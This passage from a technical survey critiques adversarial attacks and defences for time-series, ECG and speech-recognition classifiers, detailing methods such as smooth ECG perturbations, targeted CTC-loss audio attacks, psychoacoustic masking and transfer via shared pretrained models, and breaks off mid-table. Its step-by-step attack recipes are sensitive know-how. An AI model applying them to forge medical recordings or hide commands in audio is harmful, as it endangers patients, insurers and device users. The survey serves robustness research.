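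*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) instead limits how much an attack can change a series' statistical features. In two-dimensional maps of two datasets, its adversarial examples were at least as close to the originals as PGD's. The paper also proposes a test of strength, which assumes that training a network against a stronger rival attack would also protect it from the new one. This test doesn't distinguish a stronger attack from a different one, since training against even a strong attack in one norm often leaves a network vulnerable to attacks in other norms.

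### A trained attacker

PGD solves a new optimisation problem for every input. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network to generate the perturbations. During training, the classifier stays fixed, and its gradients are used to update the generator so that it causes errors. The perturbation is ε · tanh(G(x)), where G is the generator, so no value can change by more than ε. After training, the sign function replaces tanh, so every value changes by the full ε, and the attack no longer needs the classifier's gradients. An iterative version applies the generator several times.

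The tests used three two-class UCR datasets. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data, three to four times the usual size. The table shows the share of test series whose predicted class changed, for four of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Dataset and classifier | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
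| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |

Iterative FGSM, another name for BIM, had the highest rate in six of the nine combinations, although it took only ten steps. The comparison also favours the generators, because the table in *GENADA* gives the best result from several generator designs.

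The first row shows iterative FGSM failing against the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a series one step at a time. Ten steps of FGSM changed fewer of its predictions than a single step did, even though results from the iterative generator show that at least 67.4% of the predictions could change within the budget. Gradient masking or a poor step size could explain the failure. An evaluator who had run only iterative FGSM would have thought the LSTM far more robust than the other classifiers.

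A trained generator is useful for producing many perturbations quickly, but it saves little when robustness is measured only once. Ten-step FGSM on Strawberry's 370 test series takes about 7,400 queries, whereas training a one-step generator on the 613 training series would take about 245,000 queries over 200 epochs, the maximum that Baronov and colleagues allowed.

### How researchers test attacks now

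The studies from 2025 and 2026 still rely mostly on attacks from 2014 to 2017.

| Study | Gradient attacks include | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| Han | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Gradient Method, SWAP, Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 |
| Kocal and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Auto-PGD | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | PGD | 0.1 times each series' range |
| Baronov and colleagues | FGSM, iterative FGSM | 0.3 to 0.4 |

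Only Kocal and colleagues used Auto-PGD, to test detectors and choose between classifiers rather than to rank attacks. None of the four studies used AutoAttack, DDN, FMN or PDPGD. Han's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its constant fixed and limits each change to 0.1, so unlike the original, it does not search for the smallest perturbation.

Han's BIM and PGD can reach their stated budget of 0.1, because their 1,000 steps of 0.0005 could move a value by 0.5 if there were no limit. Baronov and colleagues allow steps as small as a tenth of the budget. With ten steps of that size, a value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

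The adversarial training in Han's study may have been too weak. It used 40 steps of PGD, and if each step was also 0.0005, they could move a value by only 0.02, a fifth of the budget used in the tests. Han's own defence averages the outputs of six networks, five of which alter the input first, mostly at random. Under PGD, this defence had an accuracy of 55.9% on InceptionTime, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training and 43.7% for no defence. Under BIM, adversarial training was more accurate, at 57.7% compared with 54.3% for Han's defence.

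The results of both comparisons could change under stronger tests. Han presents it as an advantage that the random changes make gradients unreliable. Athalye and colleagues had defeated similar image defences in 2018 by averaging gradients over many random draws, but Han did not test the defence against such an attack.

The attacks may also have missed errors on undefended networks. On ResNet18, 1,000 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 49.5%, almost the same as the 50.0% under a single step of FGSM. In 2019, BIM had lowered accuracy by almost 14 points more than FGSM, though on a different network and more datasets. The series still classified correctly may withstand a budget of 0.1, or the cross-entropy gradient may have rounded to zero. Running the attack with the logit margin as the loss would help to distinguish the two.

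Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that PGD can miss errors on time series. Their attack must both produce a chosen label and control the output of a program that explains the classifier's decision. On two synthetic datasets, its success rate at producing the chosen label was still about four to seven percentage points higher than PGD's with the same budget. As with the capped L1 attacks on images, the less restricted attack, here PGD, must have missed some perturbations that would have worked.

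AutoAttack would need changes to run on UCR data. Its standard code keeps every input between 0 and 1, which would cut off the negative values of a normalised series. Its DLR loss would not work on datasets with only two classes, such as Ham, Coffee, FordA and the three in the *GENADA* tests. Square Attack would have to change intervals of time instead of image patches. DDN and FMN need less adaptation, because their updates use only the gradient and the size of the perturbation.

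Short series would also suit an exact solver. A small ReLU classifier for ItalyPowerDemand would have only 24 inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction for each test series would show how much BIM and PGD overestimate it, and whether classifiers on that dataset really are hard to fool.

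## Heart recordings and smooth perturbations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A normal heartbeat appears as a small bump (the P wave) when the upper chambers activate, a tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex) when the lower chambers activate, and a broader bump (the T wave) when the lower chambers recover. A standard hospital ECG has 12 traces, called leads, while a smartwatch usually records one.

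*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes how someone could profit from attacking an ECG classifier. Malware alters a recording before the classifier receives it, the classifier labels it as showing an illness, and an insurer pays for treatment the patient does not need. A doctor may also look at the trace, so many attacks on ECGs must both stay within a perturbation budget and produce a trace that looks like it could have come from a heart and an electrode.

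### Why PGD produces square waves

PGD changes every reading by the same step size, whether its gradient is large or small, and clips the total change at the budget. With steps of 1 and a budget of 10, a reading whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there. Much of the perturbation therefore consists of flat stretches at +10 and −10, with jumps of 20 between neighbouring readings. At 300 readings per second, each jump takes about 3 milliseconds.

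Real interference has other shapes, including baseline wander (a slow drift of the whole trace), electrode movement and motion artefact. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* found that wander lowered the networks' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.04. The other two lowered it by about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on how the study converted the traces into images.

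### Smoothing inside the attack

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020, removed the square edges with an attack called smooth adversarial perturbation. It replaces each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell curve, or Gaussian kernel. The attack uses five kernels, which cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 readings and have standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10:

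1. Run 20 steps of ordinary PGD with a step size of 1 and a budget of 10. Call the resulting perturbation θ.
2. Smooth θ with each of the five kernels, average the results, and add that average to the original recording.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, working back through the smoothing.
4. Move each value of θ by 1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip it to between −10 and 10.
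5. Repeat from step 2 until θ has had 40 updates.

Each value of θ affects up to 19 readings, so its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for those readings. This is why smoothing during the attack works better than smoothing afterwards.

For example, five neighbouring readings might be 100, 104, 106, 104 and 100, with loss gradients of 1, 1, −0.2, 1 and 1. In this example, a single kernel gives half the weight to a reading and a quarter to each neighbour, and the end values repeat beyond the edge.

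| Method | Perturbation | Resulting trace | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10, 10, −10, 10, 10 | 110, 114, 96, 114, 110 | 42 |
| PGD, smoothed afterwards | 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 | 110, 109, 106, 109, 110 | 30 |
| Optimised through the smoothing | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 110, 114, 116, 114, 110 | 38 |

PGD lowers the third reading, which adds 2 units of loss but cuts a notch into the bump. Smoothing the result removes the notch but also weakens the useful changes on either side. When the attack optimizes θ through the smoothing, the gradient for the third value of θ is positive (¼ − 0.1 + ¼ = 0.4), so the attack raises this value along with the others and keeps the bump's shape.

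### The atrial fibrillation test

Han and colleagues attacked a classifier for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The data came from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals, and consisted of 8,528 single-lead recordings of about 9 to 60 seconds: 5,076 normal, 758 with atrial fibrillation, 2,415 with another rhythm and 279 that are mostly noise. The classifier was a 13-layer convolutional network from the competition. Han and colleagues trained it on 90% of the recordings, and its average accuracy on the rest was 88%. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives the budget of 10 as 10 microvolts, roughly a hundredth of the height of a typical QRS spike.

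For recordings with atrial fibrillation, the attack succeeded only if the network labeled them "normal", the most dangerous mistake. For other recordings, any wrong label counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly, which implies that accuracy on the whole test set fell from 88% to about 23%.

Han and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the successful perturbations, then smoothed and clipped the result. This still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked, so the successful perturbations were not rare.

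Two clinicians, one of them a heart-rhythm specialist, then compared original and perturbed traces. On average, they judged that both traces showed the same class in 246.5 of 250 pairs, so the attack had rarely changed the correct answer. They also tried to pick out the original trace in each pair, and were right for 95% of the PGD examples but only 62% of the smooth ones, where guessing would give 50%.

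The paper calls the smooth examples indistinguishable from real recordings, which is slightly too strong. The specialist got 65 out of 100 right, and someone guessing would score that high less than once in 500 attempts.

*ECGadv* (2019) minimises the roughness of the perturbation directly, instead of smoothing it with fixed kernels. Crowd workers found its perturbations harder to notice than those from an attack that minimised L2. Three cardiologists gave the perturbed traces the same diagnoses as the originals. *ECGadv* suggests that this was because most of the changes fell in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists relied on the intervals between peaks. The cardiologists thought that the small irregularities might be instrument noise, so a perturbation can be visible without making a doctor suspicious.

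### What smoothing does to an attack's strength

Smoothing averages values between −10 and 10, so the results also lie between −10 and 10. PGD could therefore have used any of the smooth perturbations, although most of the perturbations available to it are not smooth. The best smooth perturbation cannot do more damage than the best ordinary one with the same budget, so a lower success rate does not show that the smooth attack has a worse optimiser.

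If the smooth attack succeeds more often, though, PGD must have missed some errors, as the uncapped L1 attacks on images did.

On undefended networks trained on the PhysioNet data, smoothing weakened the attack only slightly. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured 39.1% accuracy under PGD and 42.6% under the smooth attack, both with a budget of 10. The smooth attack had 60 steps in total and PGD had 20, so smoothing may weaken the attack more than this comparison suggests.

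An evaluator could also reasonably compare the two attacks at budgets where clinicians spot their perturbations equally often, rather than at equal budgets. The smooth attack would then get a larger budget, because clinicians spotted PGD's perturbations much more often. None of these studies made this comparison.

### Noise-to-signal regularisation

Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows with the ratio

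‖w‖₁ · ε / |z|,

where z is the correct class's logit and w is that logit's gradient with respect to the input. The numerator is the most that a perturbation of size ε could change the logit if the network were linear. For the linear classifier in the opening section, with weights (2, −1, 1) and a score of 0.8, a budget of 0.1 gives a ratio of 4 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.5. The perturbation could remove at most half the score.

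Ma and Liang tested networks on two datasets with 100 steps of PGD and 100 steps of the smooth attack. MIT-BIH contains single heartbeats of 187 readings in five classes, and CPSC2018 contains 12-lead recordings in nine classes. They scaled the signals to a maximum amplitude of 1. The table gives accuracy for a small fully connected network on MIT-BIH and a convolutional network on CPSC2018.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | PGD | Smooth attack |
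|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, 0.1 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| MIT-BIH, 0.1 | Noise-to-signal penalty | 90.0% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| MIT-BIH, 0.1 | Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 90.9% | 57.1% | 24.5% |
| MIT-BIH, 0.1 | Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 89.4% | 51.0% | 11.7% |
| CPSC2018, 0.01 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.4% | 55.3% |
| CPSC2018, 0.01 | Noise-to-signal penalty | 83.3% | 67.3% | 82.2% |
| CPSC2018, 0.01 | Adversarial, budget 0.01 | 82.7% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
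| CPSC2018, 0.01 | Adversarial, budget 0.05 | 73.1% | 57.3% | 34.2% |

Ma and Liang conclude that the smooth attack is weaker than PGD. That is true for five of these eight networks, but on the other three the smooth attack reduced accuracy far more than PGD did. PGD therefore missed many errors on those three, and the worst-case accuracy of the network in the third row is at most 24.5%, not 57.1%.

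The step size may partly explain this, since Ma and Liang's default of 0.01 is as large as the entire budget on CPSC2018. On MIT-BIH it was a tenth of the budget, so something else must have hindered PGD there. The adversarial training on MIT-BIH used ten-step PGD, which may have made the networks hard for PGD to attack without making them robust to other perturbations of the same size.

There are also reasons to doubt the penalty's own results. *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* (Ma and Liang, 2020) presents an earlier version of the method. With a budget of 0.1, its fully connected network kept 69% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 61% under 100 steps. The gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues lowered accuracy further, to about 51%, which suggests gradient masking.

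The comparison is inexact because the gradient-free test covered only 810 heartbeats and used far more computation, with 2,048 random samples for each of its 100 gradient estimates. More steps or restarts might have let PGD find the same errors. Either way, 61% was too high, and Ma and Liang reported 73.4% a year later without a gradient-free test.

### Distillation with adversarial training

Shao and colleagues' defence trains two networks in turn. The first learns from clean recordings and smooth adversarial ones. The second is trained from scratch on the same kinds of recordings, but learns to match the first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. In the main tests, Shao and colleagues did not divide the logits by a constant during training, so the defence lacked the step that masked the gradients in defensive distillation.

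They attacked each defence first with perturbations made on an undefended network, then with perturbations made on the defended network. The figures are average accuracies over five training runs, under attacks with a budget of 10.

| Defence | Smooth attack, made on an undefended network | Smooth attack, made on the defended network | PGD, made on the defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 76.8% | 50.8% | 45.8% |
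| Noise-to-signal penalty | 83.6% | 73.4% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Distillation with adversarial training | 86.3% | 82.7% | 81.2% |

Distillation alone loses about 26 points once the attacker uses the right network, so it is less useful than it looks in the first column. Adding distillation to adversarial training gains two or three points, more than the usual variation between training runs.

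Shao and colleagues also raised PGD's budget from 5 to 25 and found that accuracy fell at first and then stayed constant. They present this as evidence of robustness, but their attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it could not move any reading by more than 20. Raising the budget from 20 to 25 therefore made no difference to the attack.

### Ensembles that learn different features

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. If the networks rely on different features of the signal, a perturbation that fools one may not fool the others. Wiedeman and Wang encouraged such differences in ensembles of three networks by penalising correlation between the networks' internal features and using filters to give some networks only certain frequencies.

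In the preprint *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) attacked only the first network in each ensemble. In the 2024 journal version, the attack switched to a different network at every step, so it targeted all three. The table gives accuracy on the PhysioNet data with a budget of 50, five times Han and colleagues' budget.

| Ensemble | PGD on one network | PGD on all three | Smooth attack on one | Smooth attack on all three |
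|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.9% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| Decorrelated, with frequency filters | 54.5% | 5.6% | 57.8% | 3.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.2% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 59.2% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 60.1% | 58.6% | 64.8% | 62.4% |

Combining decorrelation with filters seemed almost as robust as adversarial training until the attack used all three networks. Each of these four ensembles has the same clean accuracy in both versions, so the change in the attack probably explains most of the drop in robustness.

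The journal version argues that this ensemble is more uncertain when it is wrong, so a hospital could send the doubtful cases to a doctor. It measures uncertainty by how much the three networks disagree. It no longer presents the ensemble as more accurate under attack.

However, the attack pushed each of the three networks away from the correct class without targeting a particular wrong class, so the networks could give different wrong answers, which would register as uncertainty. Pushing all three towards the same wrong class might produce confident errors, but Wiedeman and Wang did not test this.

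Their attack on all three networks came closer to an adaptive attack than any other test of these defences. The noise-to-signal penalty and the distillation method were tested with standard attacks that used the defended network's gradients, but not with any attack designed around the defence.

### Larger perturbations and newer constraints

Recent work has put even less weight on keeping the perturbation invisible. Jia and Liao looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many different recordings. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 millivolts in some leads and 0.2 in others, 10 to 20 times Han and colleagues' budget. They also restricted the pattern to frequencies below 15 hertz and smoothed its gradient over about 50 milliseconds at each step.

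They compared this with a universal version of DeepFool, smoothed and filtered only after the attack finished. On the network that supplied the gradients, success rates were 82.5% for their method and 80.3% for DeepFool. When they applied the same patterns to a ResNet, the rates were 58.1% and 16.6%. DeepFool did better on a network that combined convolution with a transformer, at 34.8% against 31.0%. The two methods use different optimisers, so the results do not isolate the effect of smoothing during the attack.

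A more basic problem is that these may not be adversarial examples. In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the network classified the trace as a heart attack, because the pattern raised the part between the QRS spike and the T wave. Doctors also use this rise to diagnose heart attacks, and in some leads 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts is enough to count. A doctor seeing the altered trace might make the same diagnosis. The trace would then be a convincing forgery, which is still a security problem, but it would not show that the network classifies ECGs badly.

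Jia and Liao also report that a network trained against PGD had 90.2% robustness to their pattern, while one trained on their pattern had only 3.0% robustness to PGD. A defence tested only on smooth perturbations can therefore be almost useless against ordinary ones. *CPR* (2025), which has the same corresponding author, warns that defences that clean the input often fail against perturbations that imitate real heart signals. It therefore treats smooth perturbations as a severe threat.

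*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), which studies a classifier for children with congenital heart disease, uses a trained model instead of a fixed kernel to keep perturbed ECGs plausible. An encoder compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers, PGD changes those numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a trace. The decoder was trained on real ECGs, so its output should resemble one. But a limit on the compressed numbers does not translate directly into microvolts, so the attack's strength is hard to compare with that of PGD on the raw signal.

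Researchers have also attacked classifiers of brain signals. *Perturbing BEAMs* uses FGSM and its variants, as well as PGD and Carlini-Wagner, to attack networks that diagnose epilepsy from maps of electrical activity across the scalp. The attacks fooled all the map-based networks tested. A version that changed only parts of each map usually did better than one that changed the whole map. An altered map is realistic only if some recording of the brain could have produced it.

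## Speech recognition: from DeepSpeech to current audio models

A heartbeat classifier chooses one label for a recording, but a speech recogniser produces a whole sentence, and there are too many possible sentences to score each one. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack still work on speech, but the attacker needs a different loss, a gradient that passes back through the conversion of sound into frequencies, and a measure of perturbation size that reflects how audible the change is.

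### From a waveform to letters

A speech recording usually holds 16,000 readings per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. DeepSpeech, a recogniser that many early attacks targeted, cuts the recording into 50 frames per second and measures each frame's energy at different frequencies, which produces a kind of spectrogram. A recurrent network then gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space, and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

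Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient from the final loss back through the frequency step to the individual readings. This step consists of a Fourier transform, sums and logarithms, which all have derivatives, so the chain rule applies to it as it does to a layer of the network. Changing the spectrogram directly would be simpler, but frames often overlap, so an altered spectrogram, like an altered map of brain activity, may not match any possible recording.

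The loss has to deal with timing. Nobody tells the recogniser which frame each letter belongs to, so many sequences of frame labels can give the same text. DeepSpeech merges repeated labels and then removes the blanks. (A blank between two l's keeps "hello" from becoming "helo".) The probability of a phrase is the sum over all the sequences, called alignments, that reduce to it. For example, three frames can produce "hi" in five ways:

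| Alignment (– is a blank) | Probabilities of the three labels | Product |
|---|---|---|
| h h i | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| h i i | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| h – i | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| h i – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.036 |
| – h i | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |

The products add up to 0.519. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, here about 0.66. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but a computer can sum their probabilities efficiently by filling in a table similar to the one used for dynamic time warping. Because the loss covers all the alignments, an attacker who lowers it for a chosen phrase doesn't have to decide when each letter should occur.

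### What a decibel figure means

Carlini and Wagner measure distortion in decibels by comparing the perturbation's highest peak with the recording's. This is an L∞ norm scaled to the recording. On the logarithmic decibel scale, 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude and 6 dB is roughly a factor of two. A distortion of −31 dB means a ratio of 10^(−31/20), or about 0.028, so the perturbation's peak is about 1/35 of the recording's. If the speech peaks at 10,000, no reading changes by more than about 282.

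Many later papers use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, which compares the L2 norms of the recording and the perturbation:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂).

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The two measures can differ a lot because speech has high peaks and many pauses. If a recording's typical amplitude is a fifth of its peak, and the perturbation stays at its peak amplitude throughout, a distortion of −31 dB corresponds to an SNR of only 17 dB.

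### Any phrase from any recording

For a chosen phrase t, Carlini and Wagner's attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with the distortion at most τ decibels.

The penalty has the same form as in their image attack, and the limit τ has the same role as the threshold in the L∞ version of that attack. The attack starts with a high τ. Each time it succeeds, it lowers τ and continues from where it was, until it finds no further solution. The search uses Adam for at most 5,000 steps.

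"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested an attack on DeepSpeech using the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, with ten incorrect target phrases per clip. All 1,000 attacks produced the target phrase exactly, letter for letter. The average distortion was −31 dB. In 95% of cases it was between −15 and −45 dB, meaning that the perturbation's peak amplitude was between about 1/6 and 1/178 of the recording's. Each example took about an hour to generate on one graphics card, or a few minutes per example when the card generated ten at once.

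Minimizing the CTC loss makes the perturbation larger than necessary, because it keeps making every letter more certain even when only one is still wrong. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran a second stage with the alignment fixed. Its loss excludes a frame once the right letter is the most likely, and each frame has its own constant c, so one difficult letter no longer requires a large constant for every frame. The average distortion fell to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude. But these examples reliably fool only a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely label in each frame. Under beam search, which compares several alignments, the output was often close to the target phrase but didn't match it.

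| Goal | Distortion | Perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as silence | Under −45 dB | Under 1/178 |
| Chosen phrase, greedy decoder only | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Chosen phrase | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| Chosen phrase, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| 50 characters per second, one per frame | −18 dB | 1/8 |

FGSM could make DeepSpeech misspell a sentence but could not make it output a chosen phrase. Along the FGSM direction, the loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off far above the value at which the phrase appears. Carlini and Wagner take this as evidence that the near-linearity described by Goodfellow and colleagues does not hold for audio. The task may explain part of the difference, because producing a chosen sentence requires the right label in many frames at once, which is much harder than pushing one image into any wrong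 class.

A little random noise was also enough to remove the target phrase from these minimal examples. Carlini and Wagner could make the examples withstand noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder. To withstand MP3 compression, it had to be about 15 dB louder. For that attack, they computed gradients as if compression left the audio unchanged, the same kind of approximation that Athalye and colleagues used against image defences.

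### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A norm gives a change the same weight wherever it occurs in a recording, but people hear a faint hiss in a pause and miss it under a loud vowel. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect is called masking, and MP3 encoders use it to decide what to discard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used hearing thresholds to make perturbations less noticeable in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser that was only partly a neural network.

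Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the idea to Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser. They compute a masking threshold for each short window of the recording:

1. Measure the energy at each frequency and scale it so that the loudest component is at 96 dB.
2. Find the maskers, which are local peaks louder than anything close to them.
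3. Around each masker, draw a threshold that falls off on both sides, more gently towards higher frequencies.
4. Add the thresholds together, along with the faintest level a person can hear in silence.

Distances between frequencies are in Barks, the units of a scale that divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands. The table applies Qin and colleagues' formulas to a single 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz.

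| Where the perturbation lies | Loudest level that stays masked |
|---|---|
| One Bark below the masker | 45 dB |
| At the masker's frequency | 72 dB |
| One Bark above | 59 dB |
| Two Barks above | 47 dB |
| At 1,000 Hz, with no masker | 3 dB |

At the masker's frequency, a perturbation can be 69 dB louder than in silence, which is nearly 3,000 times the amplitude. An L∞ limit would allow the same change in both cases.

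In the new loss, the masking term is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold, so it is zero when no component exceeds the threshold. Minimising this term from the start proved difficult, so the attack has two stages. The first runs 1,000 steps of sign-gradient descent with a shrinking L∞ limit, much like the 2018 attack. The second drops the limit and minimises the recogniser's loss plus α times the masking term for 4,000 steps. Every 20 steps, the attack raises α by a fifth if the recogniser outputs the target phrase, and every 50 steps it lowers α by a fifth if the recogniser doesn't. ALMA and PDPGD adjust their penalties in a similar way.

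All 1,000 attacks on audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech dataset made the Lingvo speech recognizer output the attackers' chosen phrase. Without the attacks, Lingvo got only 58.6% of the sentences completely right, so it output the attackers' phrases more reliably than it transcribed ordinary speech.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online to compare recordings through headphones. Each person took one of three tests.

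| Question | Clean recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the clean one) | – | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (yes, compared with the clean one) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners who heard a masked clip on its own were unlikely to notice anything. Those who could compare it with the original did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so "imperceptible" in the title is a little too strong. Listeners also reported noise in two-thirds of their judgements of clips from an attack whose average distortion on DeepSpeech was −31 dB, so that attack was easier to hear than the 2018 figures suggested.

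The masked attack is designed to make the perturbation harder to hear. It isn't stronger than the older attack in the sense used for images, since both always succeeded and its second stage doesn't limit any norm. A perturbation can have a larger L2 norm than another and still be harder to hear, and *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, notes that jarring audio can have a small L2 norm.

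### Through the air

All these attacks feed the altered file directly to the recogniser. When a loudspeaker plays the file in a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound, delayed echoes from the walls and background noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone each weaken some frequencies. The recogniser can still transcribe ordinary speech fairly well under these conditions, but a perturbation that barely achieves its goal usually fails, because its effect depends on small changes adding up at precise moments.

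Qin and colleagues simulated playing the audio in a room, using a program that computes echoes from the room's size and the positions of the speaker and microphone. Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the masked ones worked in any simulated room. They then used Expectation over Transformation, the method that had defeated random image defences, and drew a new random room for each gradient step, so the perturbation had to work on average over many rooms.

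In 100 rooms that the attack had not used, these examples produced the exact target phrase 63% of the time, or 65% with a slightly larger limit on the perturbation. Lingvo transcribed 31% of clean sentences perfectly in the same rooms. But every listener heard noise in the altered clips. Adding the masking term lowered the share of listeners who heard noise to 83% and the success rate to about 50%. Qin and colleagues managed to add the term for only 81% of the examples, so the success rate is closer to 40% if the others count as failures.

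None of these examples worked fully in a real room. The white-box attacks that did work over the air by 2020 were loud or covered only a short distance, about 1.5 metres at most among those listed in *SoK*. Attacking the file directly is still the better way to measure how small a change can fool the recogniser, since playback only makes the attacker's task harder. But the result greatly overstates what an attacker could do to a smart speaker in a kitchen.

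### Why a target phrase rarely transfers

Targeted examples can fail after playback, which changes the sound. They are even more likely to fail on a different recogniser, which has a different decision boundary. For *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, some even with the same random seed. They made 17,243 examples with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 239,968 with PGD. None produced its target phrase on another copy. *SoK* attributes this to the small random differences that graphics cards introduce during training.

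The large totals somewhat exaggerate the evidence. The Carlini-Wagner examples came from 98 recordings and 11 phrases, with about 16 versions of each combination, and the PGD examples included about 270 versions of each. An attack also counted as successful only if it produced the exact phrase. When the target was the recogniser's own second choice for the recording, 6.5% of the low-confidence examples and 40% of the high-confidence ones transferred.

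In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues studied why adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognisers. They used a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer, with about 250,000 parameters, which recognised the spoken digits one to nine. They changed one part at a time, trained five copies of each version, and measured how often a targeted example made on one copy fooled another.

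| Version | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original, one digit spelled out letter by letter | 42% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| Learned layers instead of the fixed frequency step | 60% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits in a row | 4% |

If each digit transferred independently with a probability of 42%, all four would transfer 3% of the time, which is enough to explain the drop to 4%. For a sentence of 15 words, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Much of the apparent resistance of speech recognisers may therefore come from the test's requirement that the whole sentence match. Counting wrong words instead would show partial success.

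Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, also found that adversarial examples transfer only to a limited extent between DeepSpeech and a transformer. But *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) concludes that gradient-based examples can transfer.

One clear exception is recognisers built from the same pretrained network. Wav2Vec2 is a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, which developers then fine-tune into a recogniser. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, made targeted examples on one fine-tuned Wav2Vec2 model and tested them on another with the same pretrained network. Measured against the attacker's phrase, the second model's word error rate was 48%, and it was 61% when the two models swapped roles. Between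 recognisers trained in the ordinary way, the rate was 86% or more, meaning that very little of the phrase was transcribed.

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) extended the result to other recognisers of this type and identified self-supervised learning, the training on unlabelled speech, as the main cause. When someone fine-tunes a public speech model, the public model is therefore a useful substitute for an attacker who can't access the fine-tuned one. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studies this with fine-tuned versions of Wav2Vec2 and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser.

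### Comparing attacks on newer recognisers

Olivier and Raj also ran several attacks on seven recognisers, with the same settings for each. For untargeted attacks they used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words. These are the results for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 recordings:

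| Recogniser | Success rate | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM), encoder and decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
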